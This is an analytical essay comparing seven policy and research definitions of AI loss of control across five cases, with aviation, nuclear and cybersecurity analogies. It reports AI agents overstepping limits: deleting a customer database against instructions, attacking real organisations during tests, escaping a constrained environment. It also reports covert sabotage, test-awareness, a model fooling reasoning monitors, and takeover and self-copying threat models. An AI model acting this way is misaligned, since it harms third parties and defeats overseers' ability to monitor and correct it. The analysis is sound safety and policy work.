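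Among commentators, Griffin and Metz came close to the phrase "loss of control" when they wrote of growing concern about companies' "control over their technology". In April, before any of these disclosures, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to consider loss of control as well as misuse when assessing an earlier Anthropic model. Early versions of that model had escaped a constrained environment and, when asked to end one job, had shut down several. Verma and Tkeshelashvili classed such behaviour as a sign of risk, so they would not necessarily call the later break-ins losses of control.

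### Seven definitions, five verdicts each

The definitions differ on six questions: what people lose control of, who loses it, whether the AI has to cause the loss, whether people can regain control, how much harm has to follow, and how capable the AI has to be. The table gives the verdict that seems to fit each text best. For the Playbook, "yes" means Bounded or Strict loss of control, because Stix and colleagues do not count a Deviation as loss of control.

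| Definition | Replit deletion | 2026 test incidents | CyberChain Reaction | Gradual disempowerment | Permanent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
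| Institute for Security and Technology | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of Control Playbook | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

None of the seven definitions requires superintelligence, so the AI's capability doesn't explain any of these disagreements. A definition that required it would exclude every case except the takeover.

### The deleted database

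The customer could stop Replit's agent, so the deletion is not a loss of control under either edition of the International AI Safety Report. Stix and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the 2025 edition, even on its broadest reading, because regaining control was simple. Under their own scheme, they class the deletion as only a Deviation because it did too little damage.

The "yes" under the EU Code comes from reading its definition literally, since the definition sets no minimum level of harm. Stix and colleagues accept that people could not "reliably direct" the agent, but they think the Code was meant to cover larger events.

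A further objection is that the Code covers models, whereas Replit's agent is a product that combines a model with other software. Replit could have kept the agent away from live data without changing the model. The event was a failure to direct the model only if the model did not follow the customer's instruction, rather than the other software failing to pass it on. The instruction was explicit, so the model probably did not follow it.

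The Risk Evaluation Act's definition is easier to apply. The event counts as loss of control because the agent behaved contrary to its instructions, unless the bill's closing words, "harmful to humanity", apply to every item on its list.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, require that the operator be no longer able to "prevent, constrain, or revert" bad outcomes. The natural reading is that the operator must have lost all three abilities. If losing one were enough, nearly every accident would qualify, since nobody can prevent what has already happened. This customer could still revert the deletion, so the event does not qualify on that reading. The EU's definition contains a similar "or", but there the list of risk sources favours reading it to mean that losing one ability is enough.

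Chin and colleagues would count this as a loss of control over the customer's goal of keeping the data, because the system the customer was using could not reliably achieve it. The quick recovery makes the loss mild, but it still counts.

The column therefore splits over recoverability and harm. The definitions that require neither count the deletion, and the rest leave it out.

### The break-ins during tests

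Anthropic, Google and Meta could have ended their tests at any time, so they kept control in the International AI Safety Report's sense, but they did not use it because they did not know what was happening. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company discovered the incidents only later, in one case after seven months. When the July report came out, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in it, and neither had noticed anything. This looks like passive loss of control, but anyone who had read the logs would have had an easy and obvious way to stop the model.

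Under the EU Code, whether these events count as loss of control depends on what it means to direct a model. If it means getting the model to work only on the assigned task, Anthropic succeeded, because its models pursued only the exercise. If it also means getting the model to respect unstated limits, such as not attacking bystanders, all three developers failed at least some of the time.

Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and the results bear on the word "reliably". Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The research model that had stopped by itself carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful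 action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

Anthropic built the exercise to provoke this behaviour and is cautious about how far the simulated results apply elsewhere. Even so, a developer whose model attacks outsiders in a third of such runs can hardly claim to direct it reliably in that setting, so the answer for Anthropic's models is probably "yes". Google and Meta have published too little to support a verdict, though it would count in Google's favour if a Gemini model really does stop whenever it recognises a real company.

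The Risk Evaluation Act avoids this difficulty by referring to intentions. A system enters a loss-of-control scenario if it "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, even if it breaks no instruction. None of the companies intended to test its model on real organisations.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer instead to "authorized constraints", so the wording of Anthropic's prompts matters. None of the prompts listed systems that the model had to leave alone. The statement that there was no internet access described the environment but did not forbid anything. One could argue that the ordinary ban on breaking into other people's computers applies without being stated, but a log of permissions would not show that ban.

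OpenAI reports that the prompt for the UK institute's test, by contrast, named several systems as out of scope, and that models went beyond the scope in 19 events, two of which involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents clearly diverged from an authorised constraint. That meets only half of the definition, which also requires the operator to have lost the ability to prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. Anthropic could have constrained its models by ending the run, so the answer in its case would still be "no" even if its prompts had been stricter.

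By Chin and colleagues' definition, several parties lost control at once. The developers lost control over whether their tests harmed outsiders, and the organisations lost control over who could enter their systems. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not distinguish between parties in this way, because it applies only when AI operates outside anyone's control.

Under the Playbook, the incidents are Deviations, because the companies describe no damage close to $1.4 billion. But Stix and colleagues write that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events, and these incidents are good candidates. As with the database, the definitions disagree in this column mostly over harm and recoverability. The EU's entry is "unclear" because its definition could mean control over a model's work on its task or over all of its conduct.

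### CyberChain Reaction and the two wordings

The CyberChain Reaction scenario is a doubtful case only under the definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Stix and colleagues think it fits that definition because people have no clear path back to control, even though they eventually find one.

The story also supports the opposite reading. People take the systems offline once their trust in the AI collapses, which suggests that they already knew how to do it and had put it off because they relied on the AI. Read literally, a "clear path" includes a remedy that is known but ruinous. But disconnecting the systems does not remove the AI from firmware and backups, and perhaps nobody knows how to remove it. Kalra and Boudreaux's account is too short to show which reading is right.

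That question does not need to be settled under the 2026 wording, because regaining control is extremely costly either way. The better evidence for this is in the story, where a country short of staff and records has to disconnect its hospitals, ports and banks from their own defences. The Playbook's estimate of $13.3 trillion is weaker evidence because it covers the whole disruption, including what the AI does before anyone tries to remove it.

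The "yes" for the Institute for Security and Technology seems right even though the AI's owners had authorised it to act by itself. They presumably authorised it to block intruders, but they are much less likely to have authorised it to revoke their own access.

### Obedient systems and a permanent takeover

If every AI system obeys its owner, none has escaped human direction or misbehaved, so gradual disempowerment does not meet the definition in either the EU Code or the Risk Evaluation Act. Whether it meets the International AI Safety Report's definition is less clear. The report's editions recognise passive loss of control, which is close to this case, but their definition requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, and here the owners control them.

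The definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues has a similar gap, because nothing in this case diverges from authorised constraints. However, they also write of losing control *to* AI, which describes the case well. The definition by Chin and colleagues covers the case because humanity can no longer reliably achieve what it wants. That would not hold if people had come to want only what they get.

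The Playbook's "unclear" reflects an omission and not a judgement, because its authors left human disempowerment out of its scope.

Most of the judgments in this column depend on what people lose control of. Definitions about control of a machine exclude the case or are hard to apply to it, while a definition about control of outcomes includes it. Who loses control also matters, because the owners of AI systems may keep control while everyone else loses it.

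Every definition counts the takeover as loss of control, though three of the verdicts need a qualification. Under the Playbook, it is Strict loss of control if humanity dies out. If people survive, the degree is uncertain, but overthrowing every government would almost certainly cause at least $1.4 billion in damage.

The Institute for Security and Technology's definition covers only "undesired and unintended outcomes". Read literally, it would not apply if an operator built a superintelligence in order to give it control of the world and succeeded, even though everyone else would have lost control of their future. The Risk Evaluation Act has the same weakness, because most of its list depends on what the designers or operators intended or permitted. The EU Code's definition applies whenever humans can no longer shut the model down, whatever anyone intended.

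### Borrowing from aviation

Stix and colleagues argue that other industries' definitions are of limited use for AI because the meanings vary too much, both between and within industries, and because no industry has properly accounted for an agentic system that is itself "driving" the loss. This variation does rule out adopting a ready-made definition. But an industry's distinctions may be useful even if its definition is not, and an AI drives the loss in only some of the five cases.

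In aviation, a deviation from the intended flightpath becomes a loss of control when the crew can no longer make the aircraft respond as it should. The Playbook also has a class called Deviation, but defines its upper limit by cost. Aviation's test works better for sorting failures by what operators have to do next. Under that test, the Replit deletion was a deviation, because the customer could still stop the agent. CyberChain Reaction is a loss of control, because the administrators' commands no longer work. It would be one even if the AI had done no damage.

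The test incidents resemble what accident analysts call controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew steers a working aircraft into a mountain it cannot see. The models went where the exercise directed them, and neither the developers nor Irregular knew that this led to real organisations. The comparison fits Anthropic's account of July, but it fits the September account less well, because a model that explains away signs of a real target is more like a crew that ignores its terrain warnings. The model is the crew in this comparison, but it was the aircraft in the Replit case. Aviation's categories depend on separating the crew from the aircraft, and an AI agent can be both.

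Kwatny and colleagues' idea of a "safe set" applies well to CyberChain Reaction. They point out that an aircraft can still be flying normally when it is already too late to keep it within its limits. In the scenario, every sector depends on the AI by 2027, a year before it locks anyone out. If nobody could have removed it quickly by then, the country had left its safe set while everything still worked. An official could check for this in advance by asking how long removal would take.

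Aviation's definition of loss of control is little help in judging gradual disempowerment. Deviations in a flight can be measured because the flight has an intended path, but humanity has never agreed on an intended path for its future.

### Runaway processes and missing material

Nuclear engineers distinguish a chain reaction that nobody can limit from radioactive material that nobody can find. CyberChain Reaction resembles the first, because its AI treats delay as a risk and responds by restricting access, which causes more delay. Attempts to shut the AI down lead to further restrictions, much as the control rods at Chernobyl at first added to the reaction they were supposed to stop. For anyone who installs such a system, the comparison raises the question of whether its emergency stop could make matters worse.

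Part of what happened in the 2026 tests is better compared to missing material. For about an hour, anyone could download harmful code that Anthropic did not know was available. The company later had to search its own records for incidents that nobody had reported, as governments search old registers for orphan sources, and its first search missed one of the incidents.

Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of the company's systems in the three incidents it reported in July. The models did damage elsewhere, but the developer never lost custody of them. If a model had escaped onto other computers, stopping the original run would not have been enough, because the copies would also have had to be found and shut down.

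Neither category fits the database deletion, which was over before anyone could intervene. They also don't fit gradual disempowerment, in which nothing is missing and no single process has run away. A takeover by a superintelligence would fit both categories, since people could not limit what it did or track down every copy of it.

### Denied and lost control

MITRE separates denial of control from loss of control by asking whether operators can command their equipment again once the interference ends.

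CyberChain Reaction begins as a denial of control, because the administrators might regain access if the AI stopped. It becomes a loss of control once they cannot reach the records and the backups are contaminated, because switching off the AI does not fix either problem. In the Replit case, the customer could give commands again as soon as the agent stopped, and only the data needed restoring. The developers in the 2026 tests never lost the ability to give commands, so neither category applies.

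The same test also helps with gradual disempowerment, even though MITRE wrote it for attacks and this case has no attacker. Here the test is whether people could run a hospital, a court or a power grid if the AI stopped tomorrow. If they could, they have delegated control and can take it back. If they have lost the skills or closed the institutions they would need, the loss of control would continue after the AI stopped. The International AI Safety Report's 2026 footnote lacks a test of recoverability for its passive category, and this provides one.

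With a permanent takeover the test has nothing to work on, because the interference never ends.

### An AI that resists correction

Pilots and reactor operators can assume that their machines do not change their behavior to evade monitoring. An aircraft does not keep its bank angle just under 45 degrees to avoid setting off an alarm. An AI that resisted correction might do something similar. If it stayed below a fixed threshold between deviation and loss of control, operators would then learn only that it had chosen to stay there.

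Existing systems provide some evidence for this worry. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that in about 29 percent of the transcripts from one set of evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. When the UK institute placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors, usually covertly. It did not start any sabotage on its own in those tests.

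An AI can make the measurement unreliable even without trying to hide anything. Anthropic ran new monitors over the records of its 2026 incidents, and those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A faulty pitot tube can also mislead a flight crew, but through wrong airspeed readings rather than arguments.

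Resistance also makes remedies less reliable. Soviet engineers could correct the flaw in the Chernobyl type of reactor once they understood it, and the reactors did not develop new flaws in response. A lost caesium capsule does not move on its own, and its radioactivity slowly declines. People trying to stop an AI that copies itself, or that learns from each failed shutdown, could not count on time or repeated attempts to help. Stix and colleagues are therefore right about aviation and nuclear safety when it comes to the takeover and the later stages of CyberChain Reaction.

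The paper is less convincing about cybersecurity. Its survey of that industry covers unauthorised access to personal information but leaves out MITRE's work on industrial systems, which assumes an opponent throughout. Security engineers already plan for an opponent who adapts, hides and sabotages repairs, and CISA has told power companies to prepare for a control system that works against them. An AI that drives the loss of control would not be new to security engineers in that respect.

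The analogy fails later, when the defenders try to expel the intruder. Engineers who expel an intruder from a power grid get their equipment back, because the intruder is separate from it. In CyberChain Reaction, the intruder is the AI that hospitals and banks bought for protection. They cannot remove it without losing that protection, and they may have nothing to replace it with.
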